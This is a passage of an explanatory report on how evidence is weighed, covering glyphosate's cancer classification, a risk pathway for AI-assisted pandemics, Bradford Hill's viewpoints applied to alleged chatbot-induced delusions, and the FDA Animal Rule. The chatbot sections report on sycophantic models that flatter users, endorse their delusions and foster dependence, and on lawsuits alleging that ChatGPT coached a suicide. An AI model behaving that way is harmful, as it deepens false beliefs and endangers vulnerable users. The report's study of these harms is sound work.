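| 2A, probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells |
| 2B, possibly carcinogenic | Any one of those |
| 3, not classifiable | None of those |

Mechanistic evidence, which most medical hierarchies would put near the bottom, can also lift an agent into Group 1 when the human evidence isn't sufficient. The animal evidence must be sufficient, and there must be strong evidence from exposed people that the agent acts like known carcinogens, for example by damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system. Benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and tobacco smoke, is in Group 1 on this basis, even though no one is exposed to it alone for epidemiologists to study.

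IARC's groups rank how strong the evidence is and don't measure how large the danger is. Processed meat and tobacco are both in Group 1, but tobacco kills far more people.

### Adverse outcome pathways

Toxicologists use adverse outcome pathways as a more general way to organise mechanistic evidence. Each pathway is a chain of measurable events, from a chemical's first contact with a molecule in the body to harm in a person or population. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has coordinated work on these pathways since 2012.

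The best-established pathway ends in skin allergy. A chemical binds to proteins in the skin, skin cells respond with inflammation, immune cells called dendritic cells carry the altered protein to the lymph nodes, and T cells there multiply. The next time the person touches the chemical, a rash appears. Laboratories can test for each of the first three events without live animals. Under an OECD guideline, two agreeing results out of three are enough to decide whether a chemical is a sensitiser.

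For each link, toxicologists ask whether it makes biological sense, whether the earlier event appears sooner and at lower doses than the later one, and whether blocking the earlier event prevents the later one. The last test is usually the most informative, because blocking an event that merely accompanies the harm won't prevent the harm. The heart drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular beats but did not prevent deaths, so the assumed link between the two would have failed this test.

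### Glyphosate: one chemical, two answers

Monsanto introduced the weedkiller glyphosate as Roundup in 1974. American farmers applied about 280 million pounds of it a year between 2012 and 2018, according to the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. In March 2015 IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It based this on limited evidence in humans (mainly for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system), sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence. That November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans. In 2017 the EPA called it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

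The EPA explains the disagreement on its *Glyphosate* web page by saying that IARC asks whether a chemical can cause cancer under any conditions, whereas the EPA assesses the risk at exposures people can expect. The two agencies' work does generally differ in this way, and the difference matters a great deal for someone eating bread with traces of glyphosate in it. But it can't explain the whole disagreement, because "not likely to be carcinogenic" is one of the EPA's hazard descriptors, which assessors choose before they consider exposure. EFSA's finding was also explicitly about hazard, as was the European Chemicals Agency's 2017 decision not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen.

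The agencies also relied on different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while regulators also receive unpublished tests from manufacturers. The EPA says it had 15 acceptable animal cancer studies and that IARC used eight. The gap was wider for tests of DNA damage, according to a 2019 count by Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto. He found that the EPA had relied mostly on companies' own tests, 99 per cent of which showed no damage, while IARC had relied mostly on published tests, about 70 per cent of which showed some. Companies have an interest in negative results and journals prefer positive ones, so neither set is a fair sample.

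Some of the published tests used Roundup, which contains other ingredients to help glyphosate penetrate leaves. IARC counted these tests, while EFSA restricted its conclusion to pure glyphosate. Which tests to count depends partly on whose exposure is being assessed. ATSDR, a US federal agency that studies toxic substances, accepts that tests on the pure chemical may not reflect what happens to people who spray the product, but considers them relevant for people exposed to residues in food or water.

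The agencies weighed even the same data differently. In a Monsanto study from 1983, kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 untreated male mice, none of 49 at the lowest dose, 1 of 50 at the middle dose and 3 of 50 at the highest. A test for a trend across all four groups gives a probability of about 3 per cent that a rise this steep would occur by chance, which is statistically significant by the usual convention. Comparing only the highest-dose mice with the untreated ones gives a probability of about 32 per cent. IARC relied on the trend. The EPA and EFSA gave more weight to direct comparisons between groups and to the size of the top dose, which was 4,841 milligrams per kilogram a day, nearly five times the usual maximum for such tests.

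The EPA had itself classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen in 1985 because of this study. At that point nobody had reported a tumour in the untreated group. A pathologist working for Monsanto re-examined the slides and found one, and by 1991 the EPA had moved glyphosate to its category for chemicals with evidence that they do not cause cancer.

The human evidence is just as open to interpretation. The largest study followed more than 54,000 licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina and in 2018 reported no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Combining the results for only the most heavily exposed people across all the studies gives a risk about 40 per cent higher than that of non-users. A real effect should be clearest in the heaviest users, but selecting a subgroup also makes a chance finding more likely. The increase is well below the doubling that would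 lead a GRADE panel to raise its confidence.

Differences in how the agencies weighed the evidence probably explain more of the disagreement than the other two differences. European regulators also assessed hazard and had most of the evidence IARC had, but they reached the opposite conclusion because they were less willing to treat a few extra tumours at very high doses as a real effect.

### What the courts made of it

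In June 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the human-health part of the EPA's decision on glyphosate. The EPA had said that it couldn't tell whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but still chose the descriptor "not likely", which its own guidelines reserve for cases with robust data. Some of the outside scientists it consulted in 2016 had preferred "suggestive evidence". The EPA withdrew the rest of the decision that September, but maintains that the withdrawal doesn't make the cancer finding wrong.

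Meanwhile, about 200,000 people had made claims against Monsanto or its new owner, Bayer. Only a couple of dozen cases reached a jury, with mixed results (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*, Associated Press). John Durnell, who had sprayed the parks in his St. Louis neighbourhood for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, won $1.25 million because the label had carried no cancer warning.

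The Supreme Court overturned that result in June 2026, by seven votes to two. Federal law forbids states from adding to federal labelling requirements for pesticides. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, explains that the majority treated the EPA-approved label as the federal requirement, so a jury could not penalise Monsanto for omitting a warning the EPA had not required. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that the requirement is instead the statute's continuing ban on misleading labels, which an approved label can still violate. The justices did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

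*Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller* (Whitehurst, 2026) reports that claims about the product's design may still go ahead. A Missouri jury rejected one such claim in October. On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over about two decades. Lieb reports that average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on age, exposure and how aggressive the cancer is. The approval can still be appealed, and Bayer continues to deny that Roundup causes cancer.

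The ruling makes the EPA's weighing of the evidence more important, because juries can no longer second-guess the label. Yet the agency has withdrawn its last formal decision on glyphosate. According to *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026), the agency expected in August to finish a new assessment in late 2026, but by September it had pushed the date back to early 2027.

### Hidden discretion, and protocols as a remedy

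Glyphosate illustrates the main criticism of weight of evidence, that assessors can reach the answer they prefer through a series of technical choices few outsiders will notice. Each choice about the mouse kidneys was defensible, so an assessor who wanted to clear or condemn glyphosate could in good conscience have made the choices that led to that result.

In *De-Risking Environmental Law*, Boyd (2024), a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, takes the criticism further. Boyd argues that quantitative risk assessment turned political disputes into arguments about models and technique that can go on indefinitely. The EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxin, a pollutant from burning waste, had lasted more than 30 years, with estimates that differed a thousandfold. Boyd thinks agencies would protect people better if they accepted the uncertainty and acted on their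 legal duty to protect health. That would be faster, but an agency would still need some way of weighing evidence to choose which of the thousands of poorly studied chemicals to act on.

The usual remedy for hidden discretion is a protocol, which assessors publish before they look at the results. In it they state how they will search for studies, rate their quality, and combine the ratings into a conclusion. Anyone can then check whether they followed it.

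A new review of glyphosate tested this remedy. In late 2025 the US health department asked NIEHS to examine whether the chemical is associated with cancer. The institute's scientists wrote separate protocols for the animal and human studies, got comments from outside experts, and completed the protocols in March and April 2026. The protocols included a final step of stating how strong the evidence was. According to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*, the team dropped that step when it decided to publish the work as journal articles.

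Three draft papers appeared in November 2026, and people on both sides said the drafts supported their position. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, claimed in a press release, *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), that the findings "mirrored" IARC's. Health Nerd argued in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) that the findings basically matched the EPA's, and pointed out that the two human studies the team rated highest showed no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

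Both went too far. The summary paper concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", and that its effects were generally small and not reproduced in every study. This is weaker than IARC's "probably" and hard to reconcile with the EPA's "not likely". On the EPA's scale, it seems closest to "suggestive evidence". The team dropped the last step of its protocol, which would have given readers an official answer to debate.

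Protocols are also weaker here because the people writing them may already know the study results. A drug company registers its trial before any patient has a result, but most of the glyphosate studies had been public for years when NIEHS wrote its rules, and any toxicologist would have known which rules favoured which side. A protocol still makes departures visible, as it did in this case.

A protocol also doesn't help much if the studies are unsound. In November 2025, a journal retracted a review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe and that regulators had often cited. The review relied on unpublished Monsanto studies, and Monsanto employees may have written parts of it without credit, according to the Center for Biological Diversity. The EPA responded that the retraction changed nothing because the agency assesses the underlying studies itself and doesn't rely on reviews.

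### The "Gold Standard Science" order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires the science that federal agencies use to be reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. It also directs agencies to use a weight-of-evidence approach, which means judging the quality and relevance of each piece of information before combining it with the rest. Few toxicologists would dispute that these are good practices.

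The disputes are about two other provisions. Each agency head must appoint a senior official to deal with alleged violations, so a political appointee could decide whether a scientist weighed the evidence properly. The order also discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" unless the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent. Much of chemical regulation relies on precautionary assumptions, including a straight-line relationship between dose and risk at low doses. If an agency wanted to act against the risk of an unprecedented AI catastrophe, opponents would probably cite the same provision.

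The EPA has since dismantled much of its own system for weighing evidence. In July 2025 it announced that it would close its research office, which ran the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). IRIS had produced the government's standard assessments of the toxicity of individual chemicals for nearly forty years. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts that the EPA's deputy administrator later told staff in a memo to stop using IRIS. The offices that write the regulations will now do the assessments too. The order did not call for this. IRIS was slow, and federal auditors had warned in 2008 that it risked becoming obsolete. But giving both jobs to the same office weakens the Red Book's distinction between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it.

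The EPA now describes its reassessment of glyphosate as "gold-standard science". In August 2026 it published the list of studies it had found and asked the public to suggest others. In September it and the health department agreed to share research and fill gaps in the evidence. *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the EPA keeps the final decision and that its administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised to weigh whatever the health department's scientists produce like any other evidence. The new assessment will be the clearest indication yet of what the order means in practice.

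### A pathway for an AI-assisted pandemic

Toxicologists' pathways suggest a way to organise the evidence about an AI hazard that nobody can observe as a whole. Take the claim that a language model could help a novice start a pandemic. The chain would look something like this:

| Event | How to measure it | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives correct, specific advice | Capability evaluations | Plenty |
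| A malicious user gets the advice despite the safeguards | Paid testers try to defeat them | A fair amount |
| The advice makes a novice better at laboratory work | Uplift trials | One sizeable trial, too small to exclude a doubling of success |
| The novice obtains the materials | Test purchases | Some, mostly without AI |
| The novice makes and releases a working pathogen | No lawful experiment | A few historical attempts, all without AI |
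| The disease spreads | Records of past epidemics, and models | Plenty for natural diseases |

The data are best at the two ends of the chain, but most arguments about the hazard concern the middle. A pathway also needs evidence that each event leads to the next, and there is much less of this than there is data on the individual events. The null result of the 2025 laboratory trial suggests that high scores at the first event do not reliably lead to the third.

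The toxicologists' blocking test would work on some of these links. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with a third group that uses the same models with the safety filters on. If that group did as well as the group without filters, the filters would not be blocking anything that mattered. To test the link that involves buying materials, researchers could compare suppliers that screen orders for dangerous DNA with suppliers that don't.

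Laying out the chain also shows where AI help would matter most. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 50 per cent chance of making a sound plan, a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials and a 2 per cent chance of doing the laboratory work, or 1 in 500 overall. A model that made every plan perfect would only double the total. A model that raised success in the laboratory to 20 per cent would multiply it by ten. (The figures are invented, and a better plan would probably improve the later steps as well.)

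The analogy with chemicals has limits. Glyphosate is the same molecule it was in 1974, while a small change to a model can alter how safe it is, as the essay on forever chemicals acknowledges. A chemical also has no intent, whereas the chain above begins with a model and a person who already wants to cause a pandemic. Neither the chain nor the laboratory trial estimates how many such people there are.

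## Bradford Hill's viewpoints applied to alleged chatbot harms

When the EPA's assessors ask whether a chemical causes cancer or is only associated with it, they draw on a list by the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer. In January 1965 Hill spoke to doctors who studied work-related illnesses. These doctors often knew that a disease was common in a trade but not whether the work caused it. His address, published as *The Environment and Disease*, lists nine "viewpoints" for considering that question.

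| Viewpoint | What to ask | Example from Hill's address |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer about 200 times as often as workers not exposed to tar or oil |
| Consistency | Have different people found the link in different places and ways? | 36 studies linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Is the link confined to particular people and illnesses? | Nickel refiners had extra cancers only in the lung and nose |
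| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or early disease may change what people eat |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Nobody in the eighteenth century could explain the sweeps' cancers |
| Coherence | Does causation fit what else is known? | Lung cancer became more common as smoking did |
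| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | No refiner hired after changes at the works in 1923 got nasal cancer |
| Analogy | Do similar things do similar harm? | After thalidomide, weaker evidence would do against another drug taken in pregnancy |

Hill meant the nine viewpoints to help people decide whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. He did not intend them as a checklist, and said that none could settle the matter and none was indispensable. Most epidemiologists would now consider temporality indispensable, since a cause can't come after its effect.

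Bradford Hill's viewpoints are most needed for assessing the claim that heavy chatbot use can cause or worsen delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence against them. Newspapers call such cases "AI psychosis".

### Strength: is there an association at all?

Most of the evidence consists of individual reports. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots harmed them or someone close to them. Ninety-five people wrote about themselves and 90 about somebody else, usually a relative or partner. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions and that the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs in 50 of those. Many of the consequences were grave, including four suicides. But the clinicians agreed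 only moderately on which accounts described delusions, and they could not verify any diagnosis.

A few hundred reports are also far fewer than coincidence alone could produce. About 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Psychotic disorders begin in roughly 27 in 100,000 adults a year, so about 240,000 of these users would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI calculated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or some 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, according to *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. That estimate doesn't show an effect either, because nobody knows what the figure would be for similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

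Hospital records don't rely on people volunteering their own stories. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013 per cent) whose chatbot use appeared to have made their psychosis worse. This is probably an undercount, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. The count also can't be evidence of causation, because the researchers included patients in it only if their notes suggested that the chatbot had done harm.

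Measuring the strength of an association requires comparing people with different levels of exposure. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, which included a standard questionnaire about early signs of psychosis. Of the 952 people who gave usable responses, 846 had used generative AI. Among the 113 who used chatbots several times a day, 47 per cent scored high enough to count as being at elevated risk, compared with 26 per cent of those who used them less.

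That makes frequent users about 1.8 times as likely to be at elevated risk, a modest association. A high score only justifies a proper assessment, and most people with a high score don't have a psychotic disorder. Smokers in Hill's day died of lung cancer nine or ten times as often as non-smokers, and he thought any hidden factor powerful enough to explain that would have been easy to spot. Their death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers, and Hill accepted that it was much easier to imagine something else about smokers' lives that might be responsible. Other explanations are easy to imagine for chatbots too, since loneliness and bad sleep could each lead to both heavy use and strange ideas.

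### Consistency and specificity

Several studies describe similar cases, but they include some of the same people. The Human Line Project supplied all of Morrin's accounts and some of the chat logs in another study discussed below. It also collected the nearly 300 cases that *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites as a reason to study the problem.

Hill warned that repeating a study in the same way can repeat the same error. Suppose researchers ask ulcer patients about recent troubles at home, and ask hernia patients the same questions for comparison. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off having a hernia repaired. Troubles at home will therefore look like a cause of ulcers however many times researchers repeat the study. Researchers who recruit from a support group for people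 harmed by chatbots will likewise keep finding people who blame chatbots.

Independent evidence is scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on invented patients. In February 2026, Kumari and Otermans wrote in *Chatbot psychosis* that there were no epidemiological studies. The Vanderbilt records have since added evidence from a different source.

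The case for specificity is weaker still. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that the term lumps together conditions that psychiatrists normally keep apart, and that the delusions are of familiar kinds with a new subject. Almost half of the delusional accounts that Morrin and colleagues read involved a belief that an AI was conscious, but this doesn't show that chatbots caused the delusions, just as earlier delusions about radio and television don't show that broadcasting made people ill. A better test would be to see whether heavy users have more delusions than other people but no more of some unrelated disorder, and nobody has done it. Hill would not have made too much of the gap, because one source can cause several diseases. Milk once spread many diseases, including typhoid and scarlet fever, so insisting on a single disease would have wrongly ruled it out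 as a cause.

### Temporality: which came first?

Heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom of psychosis. A person who is becoming psychotic often sleeps badly, avoids friends and has odd ideas for months before seeing a doctor. Someone in that state has good reasons to try a chatbot, because it is available all night and will discuss the ideas for as long as the user likes. According to the scoping review, people in the early stages of a first episode already look up their delusional perceptions on search engines.

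This makes the date of a diagnosis a poor guide to what came first. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of patients with psychotic disorders who had used chatbots for harmless things such as finding recipes. Chatbots may push vulnerable people into illness, but it may also be that people in the early stages of psychosis are more drawn to chatbots, or that doctors question new patients more closely. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had triggered illness in a previously healthy person in only three.

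In the Human Line Project's accounts, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was four months. This may suggest that use began before symptoms, but only 64 accounts gave the length of use and 84 the length of symptoms. Someone may also spend eight months asking ChatGPT for help with emails before the first strange conversation.

Reverse causation would not rule out harm, though, since what a chatbot writes may worsen the illness that led someone to use it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looks for this effect in 390,447 messages donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled about 15 per cent of the users' messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

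The researchers then compared two statistical models. In the first, the chatbot echoes its user's delusions but does not influence the user. In the second, which fitted the messages far better, the chatbot and the user influence each other. Users had a strong immediate effect on what the chatbot wrote, but it faded fast, and after about two more turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's effect on itself, meaning that once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

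This is some of the best evidence available on the question, but it depends on a weak sense of "cause". One series of events Granger-causes a second if the first helps to predict the second better than the second's own past does alone. If a user is growing manic over a night, the chatbot's replies may predict the user's next messages because both reflect the mania. The chatbot's influence on the user also had a half-life of less than one turn, which provides little evidence about beliefs that last for months. The sample also included nobody who had discussed a strange idea with a chatbot without being harmed.

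Researchers could do better by recruiting people before they become ill, recording their symptoms and chatbot use every few weeks, and seeing which rises first. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) sketches such a study of chatbots and depression in teenagers, which would exclude anyone already diagnosed and follow the rest for a year. A similar study of psychosis would have to be very large, because only about three in 10,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder in a year.

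### Gradient: does more use go with more harm?

The evidence on dose is mixed. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 22 per cent of the chatbot users at elevated risk used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the others. But the two groups were about equally likely to have sessions longer than half an hour (13 and 10 per cent). This is surprising because press accounts of AI delusions usually feature very long conversations. The survey was too small to exclude a doubling of the odds, so a link with session length may have gone undetected.

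In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. This is sometimes taken as evidence of a gradient, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The researchers randomised only the form of the chatbot (text or one of two kinds of voice) and what people talked about with it. The trial had no group without a chatbot and did not measure delusions.

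It isn't clear what the dose of chatbot use would be. Cigarettes are similar enough to count, but hours with a chatbot can differ in content. Ten hours of help with a spreadsheet and ten hours of talk about a cosmic mission both count as heavy use.

### Plausibility, coherence and analogy

The case against chatbots is strongest on plausibility. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic: they flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In their randomised experiments, people who talked to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up than people who used a version that didn't flatter them, but they trusted the chatbot more.

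Those participants were quarrelling with friends and family, and overconfidence in a quarrel falls far short of delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* uses a mathematical model to link the two. The modelled user revises beliefs exactly as probability theory recommends, but can still become very confident in an outlandish idea. Restricting the simulated chatbot to true statements made such spirals less common but did not eliminate them.

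A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user with true statements by choosing which ones to make. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of having made a great discovery in physics. The chatbot offers five facts, each twice as likely to turn up if the discovery is real as if it is not. A user who takes them for a fair sample will end up 78 per cent sure.

Coherence does little to settle whether chatbots cause psychosis. The lack of an obvious national rise in psychosis since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 is only weak evidence that they don't. If 5 per cent of adults were heavy users and heavy use doubled their risk, new cases would rise by only 5 per cent, which would be easy to miss among ordinary changes in diagnosis and drug use.

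Analogies can either strengthen or weaken the case that chatbots contribute to delusions. *Technological folie à deux* (2026) is named after a rare condition in which one person acquires another's delusion, and describes feedback loops between users' biases and chatbots' tendency to agree. Sceptics prefer to compare chatbots to radio and television, which supplied the subject matter of delusions. The first analogy seems closer because chatbots, unlike radio and television, respond to what users tell them.

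### Experiment, and what could stand in for it

A trial that encouraged people's delusions to see whether they became ill would be unethical. Cheng's experiments were acceptable because the stakes were low. But they tested brief conversations, whereas *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks.

Parikh and colleagues give further reasons why AI is hard to study as an exposure. A chatbot adapts to each user, so two people with the same daily hours have in effect had different treatments. One person's use can also change what an algorithm shows their friends, which blurs the line between exposed and unexposed people. And companies keep updating the models, so the product may change between a study's first and second questionnaires.

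The last of these difficulties also gives researchers an opportunity, because a company that changes a model on a particular day changes the exposure of millions of people for reasons unrelated to their health. Parikh and colleagues suggest treating such changes as natural experiments and comparing outcomes before and after, ideally with a comparison group whose exposure stayed the same.

The timing of reported harms offers one suggestive case. Of the accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed, 86 gave a date for when the harm began, and those dates cluster between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively sycophantic, and in the same month it let ChatGPT draw on users' past conversations. Morrin and colleagues note that the cluster may merely reflect growing use. It may also reflect the timing of the survey, which opened in August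 2025, because people tend to report recent events. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the update can't by itself account for six months of cases.

The memory feature would make a better natural experiment, because OpenAI at first held it back from the United Kingdom and the European Union. If remembering past conversations makes delusions worse, first episodes should have risen more in the United States than in Britain over the following months, particularly among young adults. Researchers could also compare people who relied on GPT-4o with people who used other models, before and after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. They would need patients' consent to link OpenAI's usage records to medical records. They would also have to account for people who switched to another flattering chatbot or were upset at losing a favourite model.

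### The dispute over social media and teenagers

Researchers have had the same argument about social media for longer and with much more data. In *Applying The Bradford Hill Criteria To Social Media Use*, Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, goes through the nine viewpoints to show how they could support a causal link between social media use and poor mental health in teenagers. Lembke's examples include a British study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, in which girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media had three times the risk of depression of girls who didn't use it. Another study followed 990 young adults who were not depressed at the start. Heavier users were more likely to become depressed within six months, while depression did not predict a later increase in use.

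Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who published the article and support its general view, say in their introduction that it does not definitively establish causation. Sophie Lloyd-Hurwitz and Andrew Przybylski are more sceptical. They argue in a chapter of the World Happiness Report, summarised in UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology*, that the effects are often small and inconsistent, that many studies rely on self-reports from a single point in time, and that such findings can't easily justify sweeping policies.

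Both sides can cite the same studies. Lembke's article cites an analysis that combined 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.12 between social media use and depression. That correlation accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in depression between people, but it is an average over light and heavy users and can hide a large effect on a small group. The two sides also interpret consistency differently. Lembke's article treats agreement among many studies as support for causation, while a sceptic gives more weight to the flaws that so many of them share, much as in Hill's example of the hernia patients.

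The viewpoints can't resolve this, partly because they are loose enough for people to interpret as they like. By specificity, Hill meant that a cause is linked to particular illnesses, whereas Lembke means that no other explanation is likely. Lembke's evidence for coherence is that heavier users fare worse, which had already counted as evidence for gradient.

Hill also thought the strength of evidence needed depends on the proposed action. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. By that reasoning, the evidence on chatbots and delusions is enough to justify making chatbots less flattering, and perhaps adding a warning like those the FDA puts on drugs, but not taking chatbots away from people who use them without trouble.

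### Could it, and did it?

Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether something can cause a kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused that harm in a particular person). Hill's viewpoints concern only general causation. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but some smokers with lung cancer would have developed it anyway.

Epidemiology can sometimes estimate the probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. If exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, then among exposed people who fall ill, the share who would have stayed well without it is roughly (*R* − 1)/*R*. For smoking and lung cancer, *R* is about 10, so the share is about 90 per cent. The share passes one half when *R* exceeds 2, which is why some American courts treat a doubling of risk as a way to meet the "more likely than not" standard of civil cases. Buck and Maheux's survey found an association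 of 1.8. If that association were entirely causal, which is doubtful, and applied to delusions, the share would be 44 per cent.

A patient's history can greatly change how likely it is that a chatbot caused the harm. In the case report mentioned earlier, the clinicians attributed a manic psychosis to drugs, and the chatbot had corroborated the patient's delusions. A person with no history of illness, no drug use and a log showing that the chatbot introduced the delusion would have a much stronger claim that the chatbot caused the harm. The log would still not show what would have happened without the chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established causation.

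Courts still have to decide individual cases. In March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and Google in a case brought by a young woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had damaged her mental health. Under California law, negligence need only be a substantial factor in the harm, so a plaintiff can win even if she had other troubles. The verdict concerned one person, so it doesn't establish that social media harms teenagers in general, and it has no direct bearing on whether chatbots cause delusions.

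The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". To win damages for his death, they would have to persuade a court that the chatbot contributed to it.

State governments may have an easier task, because a state that accuses a company of misleading consumers usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused any one person's illness. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions and assisted suicides. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

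### No association, no verdict

Hill's method starts from an observed association. The link between chatbots and delusions barely meets this condition, and many of the most serious AI hazards don't meet it. No pandemic has started with AI help, so nobody can say whether such pandemics are more common where people have better models, or whether they stop when a company withdraws one. An assessor could still ask whether such a pandemic is plausible, fits what biologists know, and resembles anything that has happened before.

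## Accepting animal evidence when human trials are impossible: the FDA Animal Rule

Governments want treatments ready for anthrax spores, nerve agents and large doses of radiation, which could kill many people in an attack or an accident. To test such a treatment in a controlled trial, researchers would have to poison or infect healthy volunteers and give half of them a placebo, which they are not allowed to do. Natural cases are usually too rare for a trial, and researchers can't plan one around an unpredictable attack.

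In 2002 the FDA decided that animals could stand in for people in these cases. Under a regulation usually called the Animal Rule, it can treat well-controlled animal studies as substantial evidence of effectiveness, which other drugs need human trials to establish. An animal study used this way is a substitute test, meaning a study on a stand-in because nobody can test the real outcome. (Tests of AI models in simulated settings are another kind.)

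### Nerve gas and the Gulf War

The lack of such a rule had caused trouble over pyridostigmine, an old drug for a muscle disease that the US Army hoped would protect soldiers from the nerve agent soman. Aebersold (2011), in *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, recounts that the Army had promising animal results in the 1980s, but the FDA told it in 1988 that it could not approve the drug on that basis. In 1990, as American troops prepared to fight Iraq, the Defense Department asked to give soldiers unapproved drugs without the consent that experiments normally require. The FDA agreed, and soldiers took pyridostigmine under orders. Some veterans later blamed it for the unexplained illnesses known as Gulf War syndrome.

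In 1997 the FDA asked the public when, if ever, researchers could ethically expose volunteers to such poisons. One person suggested that developers who were confident in their drugs should test them on themselves. According to the FDA's 1999 proposal for the rule, the Defense Department replied that small doses would be uninformative because nobody could extrapolate from them to lethal ones. Lethal doses would require a completely reliable antidote in case the drug failed, and none existed for the likely weapons.

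### When the rule applies

The final regulation, the FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002), covers only treatments and vaccines for serious conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. It applies only if exposing volunteers would be unethical, studies of people exposed by accident or attack have not been feasible, and the product has no other route to approval. A company with human evidence as good as that for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for example, can't use the Animal Rule. In August 2000, when the FDA approved ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax, human studies had shown that it reached blood levels associated with survival in infected animals, and doctors already knew that it cured other infections.

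The animal evidence must then meet four conditions:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does its damage and how the product prevents it.
2. The product works in more than one species expected to respond as people would, or in a single species that scientists know well enough to predict the human response.
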